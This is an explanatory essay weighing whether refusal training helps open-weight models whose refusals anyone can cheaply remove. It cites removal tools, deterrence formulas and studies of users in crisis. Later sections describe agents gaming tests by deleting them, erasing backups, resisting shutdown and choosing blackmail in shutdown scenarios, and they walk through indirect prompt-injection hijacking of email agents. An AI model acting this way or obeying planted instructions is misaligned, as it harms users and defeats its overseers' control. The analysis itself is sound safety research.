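# Is Refusal Training Worth Doing on Open-Weight AI Models When It Can Be Cheaply Removed?

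## What refusal training does and what publishing the weights changes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model writes. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight language models. Before publishing a model, developers usually give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline requests they judge harmful, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. Developers, safety researchers and users disagree about whether the training is still worth doing.

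### Where refusals come from

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a good deal of chemistry, law, cookery and programming, but it continues text instead of answering questions, and it does not reliably refuse any of them.

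Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on a much smaller body of chosen material (fine-tuning), or has it produce answers and rewards the good ones (reinforcement learning). The model learns to refuse at this stage. The training includes thousands of requests, some of which the developer judges harmful, and the good answer to those is to decline. The model then extends the pattern to requests that weren't in its training, with errors in both directions. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026, describes harmful requests that get through, sometimes because the user has written them as a poem, and users who complain that models turn down innocuous ones. A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to answer a request it has been trained to decline. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which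 the model declines a harmless or legitimate request.

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline but leaves its knowledge in place. Suppose a developer decides that its model, which was pretrained on thousands of annotated chess games, should not discuss chess openings. In post-training, the developer shows it many questions about openings, each with a polite refusal as the right answer. The finished model then apologises when asked about the Sicilian Defence. If it is given the first ten moves of a Sicilian and asked which side stands better, however, it may well answer, because it still has that knowledge. Someone who wants the model to discuss openings again therefore only has to undo the refusals. If the developer had kept every chess book and game record out of pretraining, that person would have to teach the model the game.

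According to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), an attacker can strip real refusals "because the underlying capabilities stay in the parameters".

The knowledge itself is much harder to remove. Models acquire most of it in pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that developers have had little success in removing it afterwards.

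Refusals are only one part of what developers mean by safety training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, reports that post-training taught them to refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks, and follow an "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of whose instructions to follow when they conflict. The user ranks above the output of a tool. If an assistant opens a web page where somebody has planted the line "forward this person's emails to the following address", a model that has learned the ranking should ignore it. Ignoring that line doesn't involve refusing the user, and neither does being cautious before deleting files or accepting shutdown, so a developer could train all three behaviors without training any refusals.

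Developers can train a model to respond to harmful requests with something other than a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two variants of one model that share the same architecture, pretraining text and, apart from the method being tested, post-training. One was trained to refuse, and the other was trained in "safe completion", which means giving as much help as the safety rules allow. The paper is relevant here mainly for its design, which treats refusal training as a component that a developer can swap while leaving the rest in place. An argument for the value of safety training in general therefore doesn't establish that refusal training is worthwhile.

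### Who controls a model after release

Most people use a model through a company's app or programming interface (API). The weights stay on the company's servers, which handle every request. The company can therefore watch for abuse, close accounts, filter inputs and outputs, and quickly replace the model. These protections outside the weights, called system-level safeguards, provide a backup when a hosted model fails to refuse a request it should have refused.

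Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. People later downloaded the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could train the model past its refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

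Publishing the weights passes control of each copy to whoever runs it. A hospital that installs an open-weight model on its own machines can log what staff ask. A firm that rents out access to the model can filter requests and ban customers, much as the original developer would. Someone running the model at home has no such oversight. Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but copies already saved or posted elsewhere remain available. A developer can also ship a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave it switched off.

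*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes safety training as the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are published. That is slightly too strong, because filtering dangerous material out of the training text also protects a model after release, and the framework rates this defence highly elsewhere. But if a developer has not filtered the text, refusal training is the only protection that remains, and users can cheaply remove it.

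### What removal costs

In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 to reduce a 70-billion-parameter Meta model's refusals of harmful requests to about 1%. That result is still cited in arguments about open weights, but it is out of date, because the work then required people who knew how to train models. By May 2026, NPR reported, a free tool could remove refusals in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing around $400 was enough. Schwartz has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells safety testing, and a laptop of that kind handles only small models. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise.

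The cost of removing refusal training matters less than it might, because only one person or team has to do it for a given model. Tse and colleagues sort users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can remove a model's refusal training and post the result for ordinary users to download. Thousands of these modified models circulate under labels like "uncensored" and "abliterated". Most people who want one need only know that it exists, find it, and have a machine or hosting service that will run it.

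Whether the small effort and expense of removing refusal training deters someone depends on the person. A determined actor, who has a harmful aim and will spend real effort to get past a barrier, will remove it without much hesitation. A casual misuser also has a harmful aim but will spend little effort, skill or money on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. This is plausible, but it leaves open how many of those users meant any harm.

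Researchers are trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are safeguards in the weights that take a lot of effort to undo. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute judged in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people could still undo the safeguards added by existing fine-tuning methods in minutes. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training will undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make removal laborious. It is fair to assume that people can remove ordinary refusal training cheaply.

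### Publishing the weights and training the refusals

Arguments about open-weight safety often confuse whether to publish a model's weights with whether to train it to refuse harmful requests. The ease of removing refusals matters a lot to the decision to publish, because refusals do not make a model safe to publish if it would be dangerous without them.

Thinking Machines, an American developer, reasoned this way about its Inkling models in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusal behavior "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for an open-weight release. The company therefore made variants that comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks involving weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It published the models because the variants gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The released Inkling models still refuse harmful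 requests, although the company did not count on those refusals when it decided to publish.

Whether to train a model to refuse is a separate decision from whether to publish its weights. Once the weights are going to be published anyway, the alternative to refusal training is to release the same model as "helpful-only", trained to follow instructions and never trained to refuse. (Thinking Machines uses "helpful-only" for test variants that had learned to refuse and then unlearned it, which are good stand-ins for such a release but not quite the same.) Much of the usual evidence is irrelevant to this comparison. If a terrorist uses a copy of a model with its refusals removed, that may be a reason to regret publishing the model, but it isn't evidence that a helpful-only release would have been better, because the terrorist would have got the same help from that release with less trouble.

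Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the comparison into a formula. The paper models four release policies, two of which are open release with default safeguards and open release with minimal restrictions. With the symbols slightly simplified, the advantage of keeping the safeguards is

(δm − βfd − B) / ρ + L

Here m is the yearly harm opportunistic misusers would do if nothing deterred them, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards prevent. The capability that the release gives defenders, such as people who find and fix security holes, is d; f is the fraction of it they lose to friction; and β converts that loss into harm they would otherwise have prevented. B is the other benefits that users lose because of the safeguards, and L is any extra lasting damage from an unrestricted release that nobody can recall. Dividing by the discount rate ρ turns the yearly amounts into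 a long-run total.

The formula leaves out sophisticated adversaries because Commey assumes that they strip the safeguards and gain the same from either release. In the illustrative baseline, δ is 0.62 and f is 0.13, and safeguarded release comes out ahead. When misuse is very low, the order reverses because the safeguards have little to deter. None of these numbers was measured, and the baseline also assumes a positive L, which favours safeguards even before deterrence is counted.

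The formula is more useful as a list of what one would need to know. δ depends on the give-up rate, the share of refused harmful requesters who abandon the aim instead of finding another way. The rest are cases of displacement. If one model refuses a would-be fraudster, who then gets the same text from a copy of another model with its refusals removed, the first refusal adds nothing to δ. The formula also has no separate term for default users, who run the model as its developer released it, directly or through an app. Refusals may protect these users from harm that nobody intended. That protection would have to be subtracted from B, and if it is large enough, B becomes negative.

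The sides in this dispute emphasize different benefits and drawbacks. Policy researchers such as Commey argue that removable refusals can still deter casual misusers. Developers and the businesses that build on their models tend to stress the default user, who needs a model that behaves acceptably without further work. Some security researchers call refusals security theater that stops nobody dangerous and lets developers look responsible. People who make or use models with refusals removed say that refusals mainly burden legitimate users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal tools, complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute and Tse and colleagues put more trust in capability removal, which makes a model unable to help instead of unwilling, and especially in pretraining data filtering, which leaves dangerous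 material out of the text a model first learns from. Others, mostly people who work on platforms and governance, would rely on system-level safeguards run by the companies that host and distribute the models. Developers can combine these approaches, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining text and also training the models to refuse.

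## The case that refusals deter casual misuse

The deterrence argument is about people who could get around a refusal but won't take the trouble. Suppose a man who has just quarrelled with a former business partner opens a chat app that runs on an open-weight model. He asks it for a fake tax office letter to frighten the partner. The model declines. It is late and he has no particular plan, so he closes the app. He could have found another model to write the letter within the hour, but by morning he has lost interest.

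The argument has four premises. First, many harmful requests are impulsive or come from people who will put little effort into them. Second, the model, as its developer released it, refuses a good share of these requests. Third, some of the people it refuses give up. Fourth, the harm they would have done outweighs the burden that refusals place on everyone else. None of these premises requires refusals to be hard to remove, so easy removal weakens the argument only to the extent that it reduces the number of people who give up.

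### Who makes the argument

People more often assume that refusals deter casual misuse than argue for it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that the models follow the company's safety policies "by default" and reports how often they produced unsafe answers in tests, but its section on disallowed content doesn't discuss what users do after a refusal. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, lists refusal training among its example mitigations. It also tells developers to find evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and to consider how many malicious actors exist, how motivated they are and what other tools they have. The deterrence argument depends on roughly these factors, but the guidance leaves developers to estimate them.

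The UK AI Security Institute says that users can "trivially" disable the filters some developers ship alongside their weights, but that these filters still help against accidental harm and "unsophisticated actors". The institute was not writing about refusal training, but the same reasoning should apply to it with a little more force, because a user can simply leave a filter switched off but has to remove refusals or find a copy of the model without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but only as a concession in a sentence whose main point is that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

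Other writers treat refusals as one of several layers of defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a mixture of pretraining, post-training and evaluation techniques for open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that users can remove a model's guardrails cheaply, and values software-level protections as an addition to other layers but not as sufficient alone. This is sensible where other layers exist. But refusals may be the only barrier for a person running a model at home, so they have to be useful by themselves.

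The fullest statement of the argument is Commey's model of release policies, though its numbers are only illustrative.

### A formula for the harm avoided

A simple version of the calculation is

harm avoided = N × q × g × h

Suppose people make N harmful requests to the released model in a year, and the model refuses a share q of them. People give up on a share g of the refused requests, and each request that succeeds leads to harm h on average. Refusals then prevent N × q × g × h of harm a year. On this argument alone, refusal training is worthwhile if that amount is larger than C, the loss that refusals cause, mostly to legitimate users.

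Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic harm, which corresponds to q × g in the formula. Since q cannot exceed 1, at least 62% of the people refused would have to give up. If the model refused 80% of harmful requests, 78% of them would have to. This is a demanding assumption, though it may be right for some kinds of harm.

The formula gives very different results for casual misusers and determined actors. All the numbers in this table are invented.

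| | Casual misusers | Determined actors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests a year (N) | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Share refused (q) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Give-up rate (g) | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Average harm of a success (h) | $50 | $10 million |
| Harm if every request succeeded (N × h) | $50 million | $500 million |
| Harm avoided (N × q × g × h) | $16 million | $4.5 million |
| Share of harm avoided | 32% | 0.9% |

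The average harm from casual misusers is low because most of the answers they want would lead to nothing, while a few would cause losses of thousands of dollars. For the determined actors, an average of $10 million could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster.

Suppose the refusals cost legitimate users $5 million a year. Deterring casual misuse would outweigh that cost by $11 million, and would still outweigh it as long as more than one in eight of the casual misusers who were refused gave up. Determined actors would still be expected to cause $495.5 million of harm. In this example, the training prevents about a third of the everyday harm and almost none of the catastrophic harm. A developer could reasonably train the refusals but ignore them when deciding whether the model is safe to publish, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

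The case for refusals shouldn't rest on the $4.5 million figure, even though it is nearly enough to pay for them too. The figure comes from multiplying a guess close to zero by an enormous guess. If one determined actor in a thousand gives up instead of one in a hundred, it falls to $450,000.

The casual column multiplies averages, so it overstates the harm avoided if the people who give up most easily would have done the least harm, which is probably the case. Suppose half of the million requests come from users who would do nothing with the answer, and 70% of them give up when refused. The other half come from users who would cause $100 of harm per request on average, and only 10% of them give up. The average give-up rate is still 0.4 and the average harm is still $50, but the harm avoided falls from $16 million to $4 million (500,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $100), which is less than the assumed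 cost.

The argument that refusals deter casual misuse is strongest for harms people commit on impulse, such as sending a threat or a humiliating message about a classmate, because someone delayed by a refusal may cool off before doing any damage. It is weaker for fraud, which usually requires finding victims and collecting money. Someone prepared to do that is unlikely to give up because a chatbot refused to write the first email.

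### How many harmful requests the released model refuses

The best evidence of what people ask is a set of public chat logs that Kireyev (2026) analysed in *RAW* to find out what users do after a refusal. The study used conversations whose opening message an automated moderation tool had given more than a minimal risk score, including 2,207 with Vicuna-13b, an early open-weight model. Vicuna-13b refused one user who wanted a gangster's speech made "a little more violent" and another who wanted something bad to say, in no more than 50 words, when cursing at the neighbours.

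These requests took little effort, but it is doubtful that answering them would have done much harm. The first premise requires that many requests be both casual and harmful, and a large volume of flagged messages doesn't show that. Kireyev also notes that the two platforms behind the logs attracted enthusiasts and testers, so the mix of requests in an ordinary app could be quite different.

Refusal rates vary widely between models. Vicuna-13b refused 24% of its flagged conversations, while Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68%. Both models are old. Many of the flagged requests were harmless, so a higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better.

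More recently, OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss models on requests for content that its policies forbid. On the standard test, they avoided unsafe output about 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the category. On a harder test, meant to resemble real conversations and often several turns long, the range was 66% to 97%. Both models did worst on this test with non-violent illicit requests, where the larger scored 69% and the smaller 66%. This is a problem for the deterrence argument, because that category presumably includes a good deal of everyday crime. These figures are also only a rough guide to q, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal.

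Other developers publish less. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on Qwen-2.5 includes a brief evaluation in which the model rarely complied with requests related to crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Casper and colleagues reviewed what developers of open-weight models had written about their technical safeguards and found the documentation sparse.

A refused user can also try again. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a model refuses each attempt independently with probability q, the chance that it refuses all k attempts is qᵏ. If q is 0.8, someone who asks three times has a 49% chance of getting an answer. On a home computer, users can repeat a request for free, and nobody monitors their attempts.

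Treating repeated attempts as independent is too pessimistic for blatant requests, which a well-trained model refuses almost every time. At a refusal rate of 99%, a user who tried ten times would still have about a 90% chance of being refused every time. Kireyev estimated that Llama-2-13b-chat was more than 90% likely to refuse in nearly half of its flagged conversations. A developer who wants to deter casual misusers should therefore care about consistency as well as the average refusal rate.

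Such a developer should also care about jailbreaks, at least the ones that people can copy from a forum. Someone who pastes in a well-known jailbreak has not retrained the model, so the possibility of removing refusals through retraining is a poor reason to let that person through, unless nearly everyone uses the model inside a product with its own filters. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss family of open-weight models, takes the opposite view. It says that the team "do not pursue jailbreak resistance" because later training can undo the guardrails, and that guardrails in production should handle the problem instead. OpenAI also accepts that attackers can remove its refusals, but it tested gpt-oss against known jailbreaks and reported safe outputs 96% to 99% of the time.

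The Apertus team has since adopted a stricter test for the separate decision of whether to publish a model. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they removed the refusals from a copy of each release candidate and evaluated that copy.

### How many people give up

The give-up rate is the most important unknown in the formula. Kireyev provides the most direct evidence from AI models. The study treats the randomness in model replies as a natural experiment: when two users send nearly identical messages and the model happens to refuse only one of them, any difference in what they do next is plausibly due to the refusal. The study compared how often users sent another message after the first reply, and had enough data to do this for 13 combinations of model and user group.

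In seven of these, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The matching made a large difference. In the raw data for Koala-13b, another early open-weight model, users who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and could have been chance. People who send risky messages tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so simply counting departures after refusals overestimates deterrence.

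Even the adjusted figures don't measure g, and they could overstate or understate it. A user who leaves may have gone straight to another model, in which case the refusal only displaced the harm. The figures also miss any user who drops the idea after a refusal but would have left anyway after getting a harmful answer, because that user sends no further message in either case. The study therefore doesn't show that at most 17% of refused users give up.

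Some users persist after a refusal. In a group of GPT-3.5-turbo users selected for risky requests, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were blank, which made the model reply again and frequently produced the content it had just refused. Of the non-blank messages, 78% repeated or escalated the request. These percentages exclude everyone who left after a refusal, and no other group sent blank messages nearly as often, but the users who persisted treated refusals as a minor nuisance.

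With GPT-4o, a refusal reduced further messages by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky requests. If this pattern holds generally, refusals discourage the average user more than the users developers most want to discourage. Research on crime and suicide prevention is a better source on whether people give up after an easily bypassed barrier stops them, because it has followed them for longer.

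### Whether a ready-made copy defeats the argument

The main objection is that casual misusers can download a copy with the refusals removed. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight models with modified safety behavior, published from about 1,300 accounts. More than half came in a format suited to home computers, and together they had tens of millions of downloads. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, and most users may have had innocent reasons. But if the angry man in the chat app can search for "uncensored", click on a result and get his letter, the refusal has delayed him by only ten minutes.

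The reply is that ten minutes can be enough. He has to know that stripped models exist, bother to look for one, and get it running or find a service that will run it for him. He also has to do all this deliberately, having just been told no. If 90% of people got past each of these four hurdles, about 66% would get past all of them, and the give-up rate would be 34%. If 70% got past each, only 24% would reach the end. (These numbers are invented too, and the hurdles are not really independent, since someone who knows about stripped models can probably run one.)

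The strength of this reply depends on how the person came to the released model. Someone running it at home already has a suitable computer and the right software, and probably downloaded the model from a site where a single search would find copies with the refusals removed. The only real hurdle left for that person is deciding to go ahead. Someone who uses the model through a shopping assistant or a homework app may not know which model it is, and faces all four hurdles. Refusal training should therefore deter users of apps and hosting services much more than people who run models themselves.

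The argument is weaker because companies that build apps on open-weight models could also protect their users with filters and account checks. OpenAI tells businesses that build on gpt-oss that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. If every business did this, the refusals in the weights would add little deterrence. Many small operators probably won't, and trained refusals have the best chance of stopping casual misusers in their apps, where nothing else would stop them.

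The give-up rate, g, also depends on other developers. At present, someone refused by one mainstream model will usually be refused by the next as well, and has to look for a copy with refusals removed. If a well-known company published a helpful-only model, people refused elsewhere would have an obvious place to go, and g would fall for every other model. Applying the formula to one release at a time misses this effect, so it understates the harm of being the first major developer to drop refusals and overstates the value of being the last to keep them.

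*Decoy Direction Optimization* applies the deterrence argument to the people who remove refusals. It proposes a defence that makes the easiest removal methods harder to use, though it acknowledges that determined adversaries with enough resources can still defeat it. The defence could discourage hobbyists from making copies without refusals, but casual misusers can still download a good copy if anyone publishes one.

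### Refusal as a signal of a norm

A refusal may also work by making people realize that what they want is wrong. The man in the chat app may not have thought of his letter as impersonating an official until he read that in the refusal. He can still go elsewhere, but he can no longer tell himself that it was just a prank. If so, some people give up because they have reconsidered, and easy access to a stripped copy matters less because they no longer want what it would produce.

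Whether a refusal conveys that a request is wrong depends on its wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies models' refusals by form. Some are bare statements such as "I can't help with that." Others describe the request as illegal, inhumane or against society's moral principles. Others present a different action as the better one. A bare refusal conveys little about right and wrong, and a user could easily take it for a technical limit.

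There is little evidence that the moral content of a refusal changes what anyone does. Kireyev compared terse and long refusals from one version of GPT-4 and found that the terse ones reduced further messages by 16.6 points and the long ones by 9.6. A long refusal may keep a conversation going because it offers something else to talk about, which could be the best outcome available, so the smaller reduction doesn't necessarily count against explaining. A proper test would randomly vary the wording and follow what people did afterwards, including on other services.

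The signal can also reach the wrong people. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, reports that users whose intentions the model had misjudged felt insulted and watched. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people differently as they age, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Mistakes like this also weaken the signal for everybody, because a person who has seen a model turn down an ordinary conversation about drinking has little reason to think the next refusal means they asked for something wrong.

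## The case that safety training protects ordinary users and prevents accidents

Supporters of safety training argue that it protects ordinary users from accidental harm. A student using a homework app or a customer typing into a shop's chat window has no reason to look for a copy of the model with its refusals removed. These users get whatever behavior the developer trained, plus any safeguards the app's operator has added. Whether an attacker could easily undo the training hardly matters to them, because they leave it in place.

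This argument requires that safety training makes models better for people who use them unmodified, and the evidence for that is good for some harms and thin for others. It also requires that refusal training causes the improvement. Developers train refusals together with several other behaviors, and a model trained only on the others might protect these users just as well. The argument doesn't depend on how many people give up after a refusal, which is the main uncertainty in the argument about deterrence.

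### People in crisis

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his family would be better off without him. He hasn't asked for anything harmful, and a model that replies "I can't help with that" has failed him. If he then asks how many of his tablets would kill him, the model should withhold the number but keep talking to him and point him towards people who can help. Refusal training can teach the model to withhold the number, but it can also teach it to turn him away as soon as he mentions suicide.

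Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models, six of them open-weight, about 3,200 social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, declined to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on their source. Most of the other models hardly ever refused, but on posts from a Reddit support forum, depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault on a 29-item checklist, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. When the researchers added instructions they had developed with clinicians, faults became significantly less common in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less. A language model scored the replies, so the study can't show whether any of them would have helped a real person.

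Safety tests usually count refusals, so they are a poor guide to conversations like these. *DistressBench* (2026) scores models on the support they give, using 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's side. The median of 25 models met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, while clinicians' reference replies met 98.7%.

Requests that call for harmful details are a better test of refusals. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which compares general-purpose models with the mental health chatbot Ash, reports that DeepSeek V3 gave harmful replies 12.5% of the time on suicide and self-harm and 35.1% of the time on eating disorders. For Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, the rates were 12.7% and 38.1%. Both models withheld harmful content most of the time, but they were unreliable on eating disorders, where the person at risk is often young. A model without refusal training would presumably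 have done worse.

These short tests may also overstate how safe the models are. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open-weight models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, and failures appeared as the conversations went on. Unlike a person in crisis, the simulated users were trying to make the models fail. But a person in crisis may also talk to a chatbot for a long time. The paper cites a Belgian case that involved six weeks of conversation.

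### Children and customers

If refusals protect anyone, they should protect a child who asks a model for a diet that would starve her. She has no harmful aim and is unlikely to know that another version of the model would answer.

Developers have published little evidence on how well safety training protects children who use open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied an American open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models on harmful requests in 15 categories, with 100 conversations in each. It counts a response as safe if the model refused or helped with a different, safer aim. In the child safety category, the rates of safe responses ran from 43.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 88.5% for Muse Glimmer. This category covers requests for help with things like trafficking, abusive discipline and getting around child-protection measures, so it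 mostly measures whether a model would assist an adult who wanted to harm a child. Parents would learn more from tests that used conversations written the way a 12-year-old writes.

People who run models at home often use compressed copies, and compression could in principle damage the safety training. It barely affected Beam, whose child safety rate in the report was 87.5% at full precision and 86.0% in the most compressed version. Home users who don't otherwise modify the model should therefore get roughly the behavior that the developer measured.

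Firms that use an open-weight model to serve customers also rely on its safety training. A garden center will test its assistant on questions about compost, but it probably won't test what happens when a customer asks which of its products would kill a neighbor's dog, or when a lonely teenager starts confiding in the assistant. Refusal training gives the firm some protection in situations it didn't anticipate.

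### Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Firms often train a model further on their own material, such as past conversations with customers, and this can weaken its refusals even if the material is harmless. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* treats accidental removal as a threat separate from deliberate removal. In its scenario, a well-meaning developer fine-tunes a model for an ordinary task, then publishes the result or rents out access to it without realising that the model has become more compliant. The toolkit includes sets of 50 and 1,000 safe answers so that developers can check how much their model's refusals weaken after harmless training.

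Later work suggests that further training can also affect behavior unrelated to refusals. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. Behavior may change even when a developer is monitoring it. Reflection AI trained one copy of its base model for capabilities and another for safety, then combined what the two had learned in a single model. During that last step, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms, while answers to harmless requests rose by 9.9%. Reflection may well have considered this a good trade, but a firm that doesn't measure its model's behavior before and after fine-tuning won't know about such changes.

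Refusal training is less valuable to ordinary users because some of them use products whose makers unknowingly weakened it when fine-tuning the model. The original model's published refusal rates will overstate how well these users are protected, which gives firms a reason to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. Accidental weakening is a weak reason for developers to leave out refusal training, since a firm that starts with a helpful-only model has no trained refusals in the first place.

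### How an agent causes harm that nobody asked for

An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by sending email, editing files or running commands. A bad answer from a chatbot usually does no damage until a person acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly, sometimes before anyone has read what it wrote.

One way this happens is through a planted instruction, which security researchers call agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant opens the inbox, and the text of the messages enters the model's input along with the user's request. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.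 The assistant complies. The user sees no sign in the summary that anything is wrong and misses the deadline.

CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that agents can be hijacked because they generally combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input, so an attacker can write data that looks like an instruction. The instruction hierarchy that OpenAI taught gpt-oss is meant to prevent this, but it is only a learned behavior, and a clever enough message may overcome it.

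An agent can also do harm when there is no attacker. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make failing tests pass. After trying several repairs that don't work, the agent deletes the tests, so none fail. Or an office manager asks an agent to free up disk space, and it erases the only backups because they are the largest files. In both cases the agent followed the request literally. Training agents to check with the user before doing something irreversible would help.

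The last danger is that an agent resists being stopped. An agent working toward a goal over several days will not reach it if somebody switches it off halfway. If its training rewarded finishing tasks above everything else, it might work around the person trying to stop it, even though nobody trained it to preserve itself.

Evidence on destructive shortcuts in open-weight models is sparse. Reflection AI says its loss-of-control audits rarely drew bad behavior from Beam, and that any they did draw served the task rather than self-preservation, but this is the developer's judgement of its own model. A more realistic trial is under way in the cafeteria of the company's New York office, where Beam runs a vending business and chooses the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs supervises the trial, caps the model's spending and has a person approve bank transfers. It records what Beam attempts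 as well as what it achieves, which is sensible because the caps would otherwise hide most of the mistakes.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether models resist being shut down. It used simulated scenarios in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds material it could use for blackmail. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, acted harmfully in 98% of runs, compared with 13% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and none for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Kimi K3, another open-weight model, varied from 4% to 26% depending on how it was hosted and run. The models had no tools and wrote only a single reply, so these rates don't predict how often a working agent would blackmail anyone, but they do show that models released for general use differ widely in how they act when a scenario gives them a motive to cause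 harm.

### Tests of agent hijacking

Researchers have tested planted instructions much more thoroughly. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

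A ratio of this size matters for a business. Suppose a firm's agent reads a million emails a year and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. If the agent follows 1% of the 100 planted instructions, the firm has one incident a year. If it follows 12%, the firm has twelve. (Only the ratio comes from CAISI.)

The US government presented the evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues' competition provides some. In 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The four open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models,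 and participants hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario they tried on it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall rate, is a closed model, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself explain the vulnerability.

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages are much higher than real attackers would achieve on a first attempt, because each attack had already worked on at least one model. Participants could also see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't.

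Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relation between a model's capability and how often attacks succeeded, and it could have been chance. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but their hijacking rates were 4.8% and 8.5%. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its capability. This supports the case for safety training, because if smarter models were reliably harder to hijack, default users could just wait for them.

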